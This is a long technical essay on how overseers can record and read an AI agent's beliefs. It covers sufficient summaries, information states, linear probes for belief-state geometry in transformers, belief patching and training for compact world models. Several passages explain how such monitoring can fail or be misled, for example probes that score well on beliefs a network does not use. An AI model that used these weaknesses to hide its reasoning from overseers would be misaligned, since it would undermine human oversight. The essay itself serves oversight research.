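The result changes if the agent expects that it might later learn of a fault in sensor A. Such news would lower its confidence in the first run but not in the second, so the two histories lead to different predictions and the minimal record keeps them separate. A minimal record preserves the source of a belief only as far as the agent expects the source to matter. Overseers often investigate failures that the agent did not expect, so they also need a log of the evidence.

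### The environment's causal states and the agent's

Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the probabilities it has to reproduce. A gambler watching a fair coin might believe in streaks and expect each toss to match the last one with probability 0.8. The coin has one causal state, so a minimal record for predicting it would be blank. But the gambler's bets depend on the last toss, which a record built from the coin's causal states would omit.

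An agent might also make the opposite mistake and treat the golden mean process as a series of independent draws, giving a 1 a probability of 2/3 every time. The agent would have only one causal state, although the process has two. A record of the last symbol would wrongly suggest that the agent is certain of a 1 after each 0.

A belief record should therefore group histories by the agent's predictions. Shalizi and Crutchfield's proofs apply to any stationary distribution over sequences (one that doesn't change over time), so they also apply to a mistaken agent whose predictions form such a distribution. A record is then "sufficient" if it determines what the agent predicts, whether or not the prediction is accurate. Researchers who look for the correct belief state inside a network are instead testing how closely the network resembles an ideal predictor.

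An agent that is still learning a process usually needs a longer record than one that already knows it. If the agent knows a coin's bias, its record can be blank, but if it is still estimating the bias, it has to keep the numbers of heads and tails. A minimal record for the known process would omit these counts, even though they explain how far one more toss will move the learning agent's estimate.

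Under the theorems, a minimal summary can treat histories of zero probability in any way. This is harmless when the agent's probabilities are correct, because such histories never occur, but a mistaken agent may encounter them. For example, an agent that is certain of the golden mean rule gives zero probability to two 0s in a row, and a real sequence might contain them. Bayes' rule then requires dividing by zero, so the agent's earlier probabilities no longer determine what it should predict next. The overseer would have to examine the agent directly in this case, which is likely to matter for an audit.

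### Two models that agree about every sound

Two agents can make identical predictions but hold different beliefs about hidden states. Here are two models of a baby that is either upset or calm, both starting from even odds.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an upset baby cries in the next minute | 0.8 | 1 |
| Probability that a calm baby cries in the next minute | 0.2 | 0 |
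| What happens to the baby's state afterwards | Upset if it cried, calm if it was quiet | Stays the same with probability 0.8, otherwise switches |
| Belief that the baby is upset, after a cry | 1 | 0.8 |
| Predicted probability of another cry | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Belief that the baby is upset, after a quiet minute | 0 | 0.2 |
| Predicted probability of a cry | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both models produce a sequence in which each sound repeats with probability 0.8. They give the same probability to every possible recording, so no recording, however long, can be evidence for one over the other. They also have the same number of hidden states, so a preference for simpler models wouldn't obviously decide between them. But after a cry, an agent with model A is certain that the baby is upset, and an agent with model B is not. If both had instructions to call a doctor when the probability that the baby is upset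 passed 0.9, only the agent with model A would call.

The disagreement can be much larger. Suppose someone takes model A and splits "upset" into "hungry" and "teething", which lead to exactly the same sounds. The probability of hunger after a cry is then whatever share of upset babies the modeler assumed to be hungry, and nothing the agent hears will change it. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out more generally that anyone can elaborate a model's internal states without changing the process it generates.

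Subramanian and Mahajan (2019), in *Approximate information state for partially observed systems*, raise a related problem for learning agents. A belief state depends on the model, so it is unavailable when the model is unknown. An auditable record of beliefs about hidden states must therefore include the model that produced them. If an agent's belief drops from 1 to 0.8 after an update, the overseer needs to check whether the agent now expects something different or has merely moved from model A to model B. The overseer could tell immediately from the predictions in the table.

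### Keeping enough to make good decisions

A record could also keep only what the agent needs to choose well. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) call a summary an information state if, for each action, it gives the same expected reward as the full history and the same probabilities for the summary's next value. An agent that plans with an information state does as well as one that plans with the full history.

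An approximate information state may get the expected reward wrong by up to ε, and the distribution of its next value wrong by up to δ. Subramanian and colleagues allow several ways to measure the second error. One is to add up the absolute differences between the probabilities. Over T steps, the expected reward that the agent loses is then at most

2 × (Tε + δ × (ρ₂ + … + ρ_T))

where ρₜ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values that the planner gives to any summary at step t. The proof works backwards from the last step. Each step adds its own error in the reward and its error in predicting the next summary to the errors from later steps. The total is doubled because the planner may overrate its own plan and underrate the best one by the same amount.

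For example, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.02. Over 10 steps, the agent loses at most 2 × (0.1 + 0.45) = 1.1 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, the bound is 101, which guarantees nothing because the agent can't lose more than 100. This is a worst-case bound, so the real loss may be far smaller, but an overseer of a long-running agent can't rely on the bound alone.

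The same theory also bounds the loss from rounding. If the record gives a belief over two hidden states to the nearest percentage point, the entries are off by at most 0.01 in total. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the total lies between −10 and 10. An agent that acts on the rounded belief then loses at most 5.6. A third decimal place reduces this bound to 0.56 and takes little extra storage.

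*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) develops a version without probabilities that limits the worst-case loss. It suits an overseer who cares about the worst outcome rather than the average, although its learning example is a toy problem.

All these guarantees concern reward, not belief. Subramanian and colleagues describe a system whose state has two independent parts and whose reward depends only on the first. A summary of the first part is a perfect information state even though it can't predict what the agent will see of the second. For example, a delivery robot might earn rewards only for parcels, in a town where pedestrians never affect deliveries. Its information state could leave out every pedestrian without reducing its reward. An overseer investigating a near miss would then find nothing in the record about whether the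 robot expected someone to step into the road.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, arrange summaries by how much they keep:

- A value-only summary keeps what determines the best achievable reward after each action.
- A self-predictive summary is an information state. It gives the expected reward and predicts its own next value.
- An observation-predictive summary gives the expected reward, predicts the next observation and can update itself from each new observation.

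Every observation-predictive summary is self-predictive, and every self-predictive summary determines the best achievable reward, but neither converse holds. Without the reward condition, a summary that always equals 7 would count as self-predictive, because it predicts its own next value perfectly.

Developers may have good reasons to prefer the smaller summaries. When Ni and colleagues added up to 256 dimensions of random noise to what simulated robots observed, agents trained to predict observations got worse much faster than agents trained to predict their own summaries. But on 20 grid-world tasks with limited views and rare rewards, the agents that predicted observations learned best. Still, in noisy environments, a developer who optimizes for performance is likely to choose a summary that drops whatever doesn't affect the reward, which may include information an overseer wants.

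### Beliefs that make no difference to predictions

Predicting every observation is not enough either, because a predictive state that does so may not determine the agent's expected reward. Baisero and Amato (2021) prove this in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, using a POMDP with many hidden states but only one possible observation. Every test then succeeds with probability 1, so the predictive state never changes. The agent's actions can still change the hidden state and, with it, the expected reward, so the expected reward cannot be a function of the predictive state.

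Suppose the minder in the baby problem wears earplugs and hears nothing. Right after a feed, the minder knows that the baby is sated. After ignoring the baby for ten steps, the minder should put the probability of hunger at 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. This change in belief is a good reason to feed the baby, but the predictive state stays the same throughout because the minder always expects silence.

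Baisero and Amato also give an exact condition for a linear predictive state to be enough. For each action, the vector of its rewards across the hidden states must be a weighted sum of the core tests' outcome vectors. The same weights then turn the predictions into the expected reward.

The condition fails in a problem called load/unload. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells and earns a reward for picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. It sees only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere between. The load has no effect on what the agent will see, so the predictive state merges "carrying" with "not carrying", although the agent can work out which is true from the end it last visited. The best linear approximation of the rewards assigns a reward of 0.5 to being at either end, loaded or not. An agent that plans with this approximation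 goes to one end and stays there. In tests it earned an average of 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for random actions.

The condition failed in 8 of the 63 problems that Baisero and Amato checked. They could solve six of these eight, and in five of the six the approximate rewards led to a worse policy. Most of the 63 are small textbook problems, so the share is weak evidence of how common the failure would be in a deployed system.

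The reward-predictive state representation fixes this problem by adding one final action to each test. Each entry is the probability that the test succeeds multiplied by the expected reward of the final action afterwards. If that action is a dummy that always earns a reward of 1, the entry equals the test's probability, so the new record contains everything the old one did. It never needs more entries than there are hidden states, and a search much like the one for core tests finds which entries it needs. In the six problems that could be solved, planning with this record earned the same rewards as planning with the belief state.

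However, the new entries are harder to check against events. Baisero and Amato note that rewards are often available in training but not once the agent is running. Without them, the overseer could check the predicted observations against what happened, but not the predicted rewards.

### Choosing a summary for an audit

The right summary depends on what the overseer wants to find out. In each row, the summary should reproduce the agent's own predictions and expected rewards, even where they are wrong.

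| The overseer's question | Summary to keep | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent expect to observe? | Predictive state | Hidden facts that don't affect observations |
| How good did the agent think each action was? | Information state | Anything that doesn't affect reward |
| What did it expect, and why did it prefer this action? | Reward-predictive state | Hidden facts that affect neither observations nor reward |
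| How much reward could compressing the history have cost? | Approximate information state, with its ε and δ | Anything that doesn't affect reward, and small differences that do |
| What did it believe about a particular hidden fact? | Belief state, stored with its model | Hidden facts that the model doesn't include |
| What evidence led it to this belief? | Log of the evidence | The agent's interpretation of the evidence |

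For most investigations of a harmful action, the reward-predictive state and a log of the evidence would be a sensible starting point. An overseer can also adapt the reward-predictive state, because its mathematics works for any quantity that depends on the hidden state and the action. In the delivery example, the overseer could add the expected number of near misses as a second "reward". The record would then have to keep whatever the robot believed about pedestrians that affected this number, even if the robot got no reward for avoiding them. The robot's model would have to include pedestrians, and the overseer would have to choose the quantity before the run, because the overseer can't recover dropped information from a compressed record.

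## How to read the summary out of a trained network

The summaries described so far are mathematical objects, but a trained network contains only activations, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. An overseer has to find out whether the activations contain a summary and, if so, how to extract it. Researchers have developed a method for this on networks that predict artificial data, because with such data they can calculate the correct belief at every step and look for it in the activations.

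### The readout procedure

Much of this research uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for beliefs about Mess3 in a small transformer.

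1. Choose a process with known hidden structure and train a network to predict its next token.
2. Use Bayes' rule to compute the correct belief state after every possible input. An observer who starts with equal odds and sees an A should give state A a probability of 0.85. A second A raises this to 0.97, and a B instead lowers it to 0.36.
3. Run the network on the same inputs and record its activations at every position. In this network, the residual stream has 64 numbers.
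4. Use linear regression to find the weights W and constants c for which Wa + c comes closest to the correct belief, where a is the list of activations.
5. Apply this map to inputs that played no part in the fit. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the correct beliefs that the map reproduces.
6. Run controls, to see whether a good score has some other explanation.

The beliefs from step 2, together with the probabilities of moving from one to another, make up the mixed-state presentation of the process. Mess3 has only three hidden states, but its observer can pass through infinitely many beliefs. Each belief is three probabilities that sum to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points an observer can reach form the belief-state geometry. In Mess3, seeing an A moves every point toward the A corner and squeezes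 the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. B and C do the same at the other corners. Each further letter squeezes these copies again, producing a fractal.

Shai and colleagues found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream on which the activations formed this fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs placed the other 80% about as accurately as a map fitted on all of them. The fractal sharpened gradually during training. To check that regression could not draw a fractal from any 64 numbers, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so that the targets still formed a fractal but each activation was paired with the wrong belief. The map fitted to these pairs sent every activation to the center of the triangle rather than reproducing the fractal.

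### Distinctions that matter only later

In Mess3, the correct probabilities for the next letter determine the belief exactly, so a network that represented only its next prediction would pass the same test. A belief record needs more than the next prediction, because two histories can lead to the same probabilities for the next observation but different probabilities for later ones.

For example, Shai and colleagues describe a process that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose the observer doesn't know where in the cycle the process started. After "01", the next bit must be the random one. After "10", it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, so the probability of a 0 is 1/2 in both cases. But for the bit after that, the probability of a 0 is 1 after "01" and only 1/4 after "10".

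A network that merged these two histories would predict the next token just as well, but it would do worse one step later, when the bit that differs becomes the next token. Training on next tokens therefore also rewards keeping information about the more distant future. A recurrent network has to carry everything forward in its internal state, so the best predictor must keep apart all histories that belong to different causal states. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens and work out the distinction when it needs it. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that transformers keep these distinctions too.

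Shai and colleagues tested this on the Random-Random-XOR process, which emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. For each pair of beliefs, they measured how far apart the network represented them. The distances between the correct beliefs explained these measurements with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions.

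However, they found this geometry only when they combined the activations of all the layers. The final layer had lost much of it, probably because that layer only has to produce the next prediction. An overseer who recorded only one layer would have concluded that the network kept no such beliefs. More generally, a failed linear fit is weak evidence that a network lacks these beliefs. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with weights handwritten by Rick Goldstein that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

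### What a high score can hide

A linear map can also score well when the network itself has computed little of the belief. The activations contain traces of recent tokens, and a regression on enough activation values can turn these traces into a fair estimate of the belief. Each control below tests a different explanation of this kind.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the beliefs among the inputs | Regression can produce the target shape from any activations |
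| Fit the map to an untrained network | The architecture passes on the inputs, and the map does the inference |
| Predict the belief from the last few tokens | A short memory is enough |
| Predict the belief from the correct next-token probabilities | The network represents only its next prediction |
| Fit the map to the belief from two steps earlier | The activations contain only an out-of-date belief |

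The untrained network is an especially important control. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) examined 15 transformers that predicted almost as well as Bayes' rule allows. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.925 on easy processes, 0.849 on medium ones and 0.777 on hard ones. However, the probes did not reliably do better on trained networks than on untrained ones, and a baseline that used only the last four tokens did at least as well.

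*When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) adds a check to the belief probe: a second probe trained to reconstruct the raw inputs from the same activations. If both probes succeed, the network may only have stored its inputs, and the belief probe may have computed the belief from them. For an audit, I would put more weight on how much the score improves during training than on the final score.

### How attention builds a belief

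Bayes' rule processes a history one token at a time, starting each update from the previous belief. A transformer's attention instead adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens in parallel at each position. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a transformer can do when limited to this kind of parallel addition.

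The constrained update starts with the long-run average belief. For each token so far, it adds the correction an observer would make after seeing only that token. The correction is smaller for tokens further back, because the hidden state may have changed since then. In Mess3, each step back multiplies the correction by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states.

Suppose x is 0.15 and each state emits its own letter with probability 0.6. A single A raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.600, a correction of 0.267. One step later, this correction has shrunk to 0.147. After two As, the constrained update gives 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 = 0.747, which is close to the correct value of 0.735. But after a long run of As it approaches 0.926, while the correct value is 0.818, because adding the corrections independently gives repeated evidence too much weight.

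Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in trained one-layer transformers. The attention weights fell with distance at the predicted rate, and the activations just after attention formed a fractal that matched the constrained update. The next block of the network, which processes each position separately, transformed this fractal into the correct geometry. The match was close when states emitted their own letters with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside this range.

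The theory also predicted that a transformer with one attention head would fail when x is greater than one third. Above that value, the corrections alternate between positive and negative from one step to the next, but attention weights can't be negative. The one-head transformer learned only part of the geometry, and adding a second head fixed this.

A belief record therefore has to specify where in the network its entries come from. An overseer who treated the sum halfway through the layer as the network's belief would wrongly conclude that the network was overconfident after a long run of As, even though its final activations had corrected the error.

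### Separate beliefs about separate facts

Real agents need beliefs about many things at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, but an agent that keeps a separate belief about each fact needs only ten numbers, which are also much easier to read than 1,024.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five small processes running side by side. Each token was a single code for all five outputs, and nothing in the data indicated that it had parts. A joint belief about all five processes needs 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the separate beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Larger networks, which had enough room for the joint belief,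 also kept the beliefs separate.

The networks learned separate beliefs about the five processes even when this made their predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, without marking which. A random token is misleading about all five processes at once, so the correct beliefs about them become correlated, and keeping the beliefs separate loses information. At every noise level, the networks still learned separate beliefs within a few hundred training steps and added dimensions only later. With 20% noise, their beliefs stayed close to separate throughout training.

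This tendency makes a record more readable but may also make it less complete. Suppose a crying baby either is hungry or has an earache, but almost never both. Two separate entries of 0.5 would imply a 25% chance of both. An overseer who found these entries would have to check whether the network had missed the connection or stored it somewhere the map didn't read.

The facts can also influence each other. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) generated data from two simple artificial agents, each taking the other's output as input. They prove that an observer who sees both outputs can keep a separate belief about each agent without losing information, provided the beliefs start out independent. Transformers trained on the data kept the beliefs separate, and linear probes recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992 on held-out sequences.

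Part of this score came from the inputs. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles, the probes reached at least 0.83 before any training. But training reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280, so the networks had learned far more than an untrained network passes on from its inputs. In a version with three to five agents passing messages in a ring, the activations used about as many dimensions as separate beliefs would need. For three agents, that is 24 dimensions, compared with 728 for a joint belief.

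These results do not show that a network can infer how many agents produced its data. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two output streams can be described as two agents in a loop. If a record has one entry per agent, the division may be only a convenient way to describe the data.

Removing observations can make an agent's beliefs more complicated, and with them the record an overseer reads. Ehrlich and colleagues study this effect under the name coarse-graining. An observer who sees both agents' messages knows what each agent received and can update the two beliefs separately. If one agent's messages are missing, the observer has to guess them, and each guess affects its beliefs about both agents. In one family of processes, this increased the correct belief from 8 dimensions to about 22. The trained networks also needed more dimensions, averaging 16 when they saw both streams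 and 27 or 28 when they saw only one, and the number rose in all ten comparisons.

### Changing a belief to see what the output does

A linear map can find a belief that has no effect on what the network does. To test for this, Ehrlich and colleagues used belief patching, which replaces the part of the activations that encodes a belief with the part from another history.

They first fitted a second linear map, from beliefs back to activations. They then took the belief about one agent from a randomly chosen sequence and used the map to calculate how the activations would differ if they encoded that belief. They added this difference to the final layer's activations and let the network make its prediction. If the network uses the belief, the new prediction should match what Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief, with the belief about the other agent unchanged.

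They scored the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

gap closed = 1 − (KL divergence from the target after the edit) ÷ (KL divergence from the target without the edit)

Patching closed about 98% of the gap. Moving the belief only part of the way also moved the prediction part of the way, as it should if the network computes its output from the belief.

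The direction of the map matters. Ehrlich and colleagues report that probes sometimes pick up small patterns in the activations that mirror the belief but have little effect on the output, so running the probe backwards was not a reliable way to edit the belief. The 2024 Mess3 experiment did not include an intervention. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) re-examines the network from that experiment and argues that probes without regularization, a penalty on large weights, favor features that fail under intervention. An overseer's probe could therefore score almost perfectly while reading a copy of the belief that the network hardly uses.

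Patching also failed for some processes. When one of the two agents was a two-state process called the simple nonunifilar source, the edits closed only 74% and 90% of the gap in one arrangement. In the other arrangement, they closed 69% for that agent, and editing its partner left the output 41% farther from the target than making no edit. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why. Until someone can explain these failures, success on one process is a poor guarantee of success on another, so an overseer would have to repeat the test for each kind of belief in the record.

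The successful edits changed the final layer's activations at the last position, after which the network only rescales them and converts them into a prediction. These edits show that the next prediction depends on the belief, but they can't show that the network uses the belief to form its later beliefs.

### Searching in language models

The networks described so far were small and trained on the process in question. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested whether pretrained language models form such beliefs about a process that is new to them and appears only in the prompt. Six open language models each received 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The best layer's R² was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process, and the shuffled control's was close to zero.

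A stricter control gave a more mixed result. For three of the four process families, the activations scored surprisingly well even when the letters came from a simplified process with little or no memory, so the high scores partly reflect the method. But for most processes, the score was higher when the data had its full structure. For two of the families, the activations contained more information about the belief than the correct next-token probabilities did.

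Editing the belief at the last ten positions worked best in the final third of the layers. The models' predictions then matched the new belief about as well as their normal predictions matched the original one. Later layers seemed to undo edits made too early in the network and restore the original prediction. It is unclear whether the edited beliefs affect anything beyond the next token.

Some beliefs don't fit a single linear map. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. As the mean changed, the model's activations moved along a curve. A probe that separated two neighboring means worked for nearby values but got worse farther away. When they pushed the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward one of 700, the predictions had much too wide a spread as they passed through 500. Moving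 along the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value. A record of beliefs about a continuous quantity, such as a distance or a price, may therefore need several local maps.

Ordinary text is harder because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, addressed this by adding one. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The active direction followed a known rule, usually staying the same and occasionally moving to a neighbor. A small transformer trained on about 100 million tokens of this text represented the correct belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. It identified the direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer.

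However, a control network reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. It had learned from text in which the direction could jump to any of the same eight, so there was no ring to learn. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the current direction in the text, and only about 0.08 came from learning how the direction tends to change.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for signs of beliefs in the language model Gemma-2-9B without known correct beliefs to compare against. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson grouped related features and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. On an artificial process with five known parts, this method recovered all five,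 with an average R² of 0.61.

It found 13 candidate groups in Gemma. If a group encodes a belief, a position inside its shape should predict the model's next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 passed this test on at least one set of samples, and none of three groups of randomly chosen features did. Only one of the five also responded well to steering. It seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person, and its steering score was 0.42, compared with up to 0.36 for the random groups. But this group passed the prediction test only near the corners of its shape, where a belief is almost certain, and failed in the middle, where mixed beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is too weak to support an audit.

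### Correct beliefs and the network's own

Almost all of these methods fit the map to correct beliefs, which researchers can calculate because they built the process. Nobody has that process for a deployed agent, so the correct beliefs can't be calculated the same way. Shai and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that the full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold only a compressed version, and it is unclear what the compression would drop.

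Even when the correct beliefs are available, fitting to them can hide the agent's mistakes. For example, the agent from the first section wrongly believes that sated babies cry half the time. It gives hunger a probability of 0.66 after a cry and 0.33 after a quiet step, when the correct values are 0.91 and 0.21. A linear map that multiplies the agent's belief by about 2.08 and subtracts 0.47 converts both values to the correct ones. The fit is perfect, but the resulting record shows correct beliefs that the agent doesn't have.

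Something similar may have happened in the language models. On four representative processes, one model predicted only about as well as a predictor that remembers the last 4 to 11 letters. Yet in most cases, a simple readout of the model's activations, fitted to the correct probabilities, predicted better than the model did. The activations contained information that the model didn't fully use, so a record based on such a readout would make the model look better informed than its behavior suggests.

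Other common targets have related problems. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) fits its probes to the beliefs of an ideal assistant, and notes that the probes can't show whether a model's predictions depend on those beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) trains its probes to predict the true state of a small grid world, such as whether the agent holds a key. Such a probe estimates what someone could infer from the activations, which may be more than the agent has inferred.

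A linear map also can't distinguish between models that make the same predictions. In the previous section, models A and B of the upset baby made the same predictions about every sound but gave different probabilities that the baby was upset. Each set of beliefs is a linear function of the other, so a map could recover either from the same activations with the same score. The belief in the record would therefore depend on which model the overseer chose.

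For these reasons, I think an overseer should fit the map to the network's own predictions where possible. A network that predicts the next token also assigns a probability to every longer continuation, which the overseer can compute by multiplying the probabilities the network gives to each successive token. The overseer can do this for a fixed list of tests after many different histories, then fit a map from the activations to the results. After a quiet step, the mistaken agent expects a cry with probability 0.62 if it ignores the baby again, but the correct probability is 0.30. A map fitted to the agent's own predictions would give 0.62. This method needs no knowledge of the true process, but it works only if the network makes predictions, and an agent trained only to choose actions may never make any.

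## How to train an agent that keeps a readable summary

An agent's choices contain evidence of what it predicts, even if it never outputs a prediction, and a sufficiently capable agent's choices may contain a lot of this evidence. Developers can also add training objectives that make the agent form predictions and store them in a known place.

### What competence guarantees

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Anyone who can query the agent can compute this model from its choices, without examining the agent's internals.

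The agent sees the full state of a finite environment and receives a goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then push it and have it open", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

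The method uses either-or goals. Suppose the overseer wants to know how likely a stiff door is to open when pushed. The overseer tells the agent to either step left, push the door 20 times and have it open at most k times, or step right, push it 20 times and have it open more than k times. The pushes are the same either way, so the agent's only decision is the first step, and a competent agent chooses the side whose outcome is more likely. When k is small it usually steps right, and when k is 20 it steps left. The value of k at which it switches, divided by 20, estimates the probability that the door opens.

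If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate for an event with probability 0.1 is within 0.045 of the true value. For an event with probability 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be highly competent in this sense and still know almost nothing about rare events, which include most accidents.

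Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle. The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even approximate transition probabilities from such agents.

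The main difficulty for an audit is that the method recovers the environment's true dynamics, while the overseer wants the agent's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that assumes the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. The same queries then recover that model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

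The recovered model also describes only how the world changes, not what the agent believes about its present situation. It corresponds to the rules for updating a belief record, without the record's entries. In a fully observed environment there are no entries to recover, because the agent can see the current state.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent that flips a coin on every either-or goal can have a failure rate of one half, and its choices provide no evidence of what it knows. However, the goals have to refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it did. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent in a world where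 every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden dynamics. Competence therefore guarantees that an agent knows hidden facts only if the agent is competent at goals about those facts, and a developer would need some way to score such goals.

### Good behavior with redundant memory

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined what competent agents store internally. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each 20-step episode had new unknown quantities, such as the bias of a coin, so the networks had to learn how to learn them, which is called meta-learning. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from an ideal Bayesian agent.

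Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states, using state-machine simulation, a method from theoretical computer science. A state machine takes an input, produces an output and moves to a new state. Machine M simulates machine N if a single map translates N's states into M's states so that every run of N becomes a valid run of M with the same inputs and outputs. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

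Neural networks rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the test measures how close they come:

1. Give both agents the same histories and record their states at every step. In a bandit task, one agent chooses the actions and the other receives the same actions and rewards.
2. Reduce each agent's states to their main directions of variation, using as many directions as the ideal agent's summary has numbers, and put them on a common scale.
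3. Train a small network to translate the first agent's states into the second's.
4. Measure the state error, which is the mean squared difference between the translated states and the states the second agent actually had.
5. Let the second agent produce outputs from the translated states, and compare them with the first agent's outputs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 in the other direction.

Translating the trained agent's states into ideal beliefs tests whether its memory determines the correct belief, much as a probe does. Translating in the other direction tests whether the agent stores anything more. If an agent passes only the first test, its summary is sufficient but may be far from minimal.

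Mikulik and colleagues found that translating the agent's states into beliefs worked well, but translating beliefs into the agent's states often produced noticeably wrong outputs. They suspect that the networks kept distinctions that don't matter. For example, an ideal agent that starts out treating every coin bias as equally likely is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, and gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next flip. A network might have a different state for each order, and a map from beliefs to states can return only one of them. The training didn't penalize such duplicates.

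Even untrained networks had a low agent-to-belief state error on the bandit tasks. A large random recurrent network tends to give each history its own state, and a flexible enough translator can then compute the belief from the history. An overseer who tested only the agent-to-belief direction might therefore mistake a disorganized log of the inputs for a belief.

These findings are compatible with the theorem. Richens and colleagues show that a general agent's choices contain information about its environment, but a network can store this information in any form, with any amount of redundancy. Developers who want a compact record in a known place have to train the network to keep one.

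### Predicting the next hidden state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add an objective to standard transformer training. The hidden state hₜ is the final layer's output at position t, from which the output head computes the next token's probabilities. During training, a second, much smaller network called the dynamics model must predict hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and the next token.

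They prove that hₜ is a sufficient statistic for all future tokens if training achieves both of the following:

- Next-token consistency: the output head gives the correct probabilities for the next token from hₜ alone.
- Transition consistency: the dynamics model gives the correct hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and the next token alone.

The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. Just before the last token, only one token remains, so next-token consistency makes the hidden state sufficient. Now suppose that hₜ₊₁ is sufficient. Starting from hₜ, the output head gives the probabilities of the next token, and for each possible token the dynamics model gives the resulting hₜ₊₁. That state determines the probabilities of everything later. The probability of any future is therefore

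P(next token | hₜ) × P(later tokens | hₜ₊₁)

and both factors can be computed from hₜ. So hₜ is sufficient too, and the argument repeats back to the start.

Next-token consistency alone is not enough, because attention lets a transformer look up earlier tokens. In the previous section's process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, a transformer could therefore have the same final hidden state after "01" and after "10". The dynamics model has no access to earlier tokens, so if the next bit is 0, it would receive identical inputs in the two cases. But the next hidden states must differ, because the bit after that is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The added objective therefore penalizes the kind of merging that Shai and colleagues found in the final layer of their Random-Random-XOR transformer.

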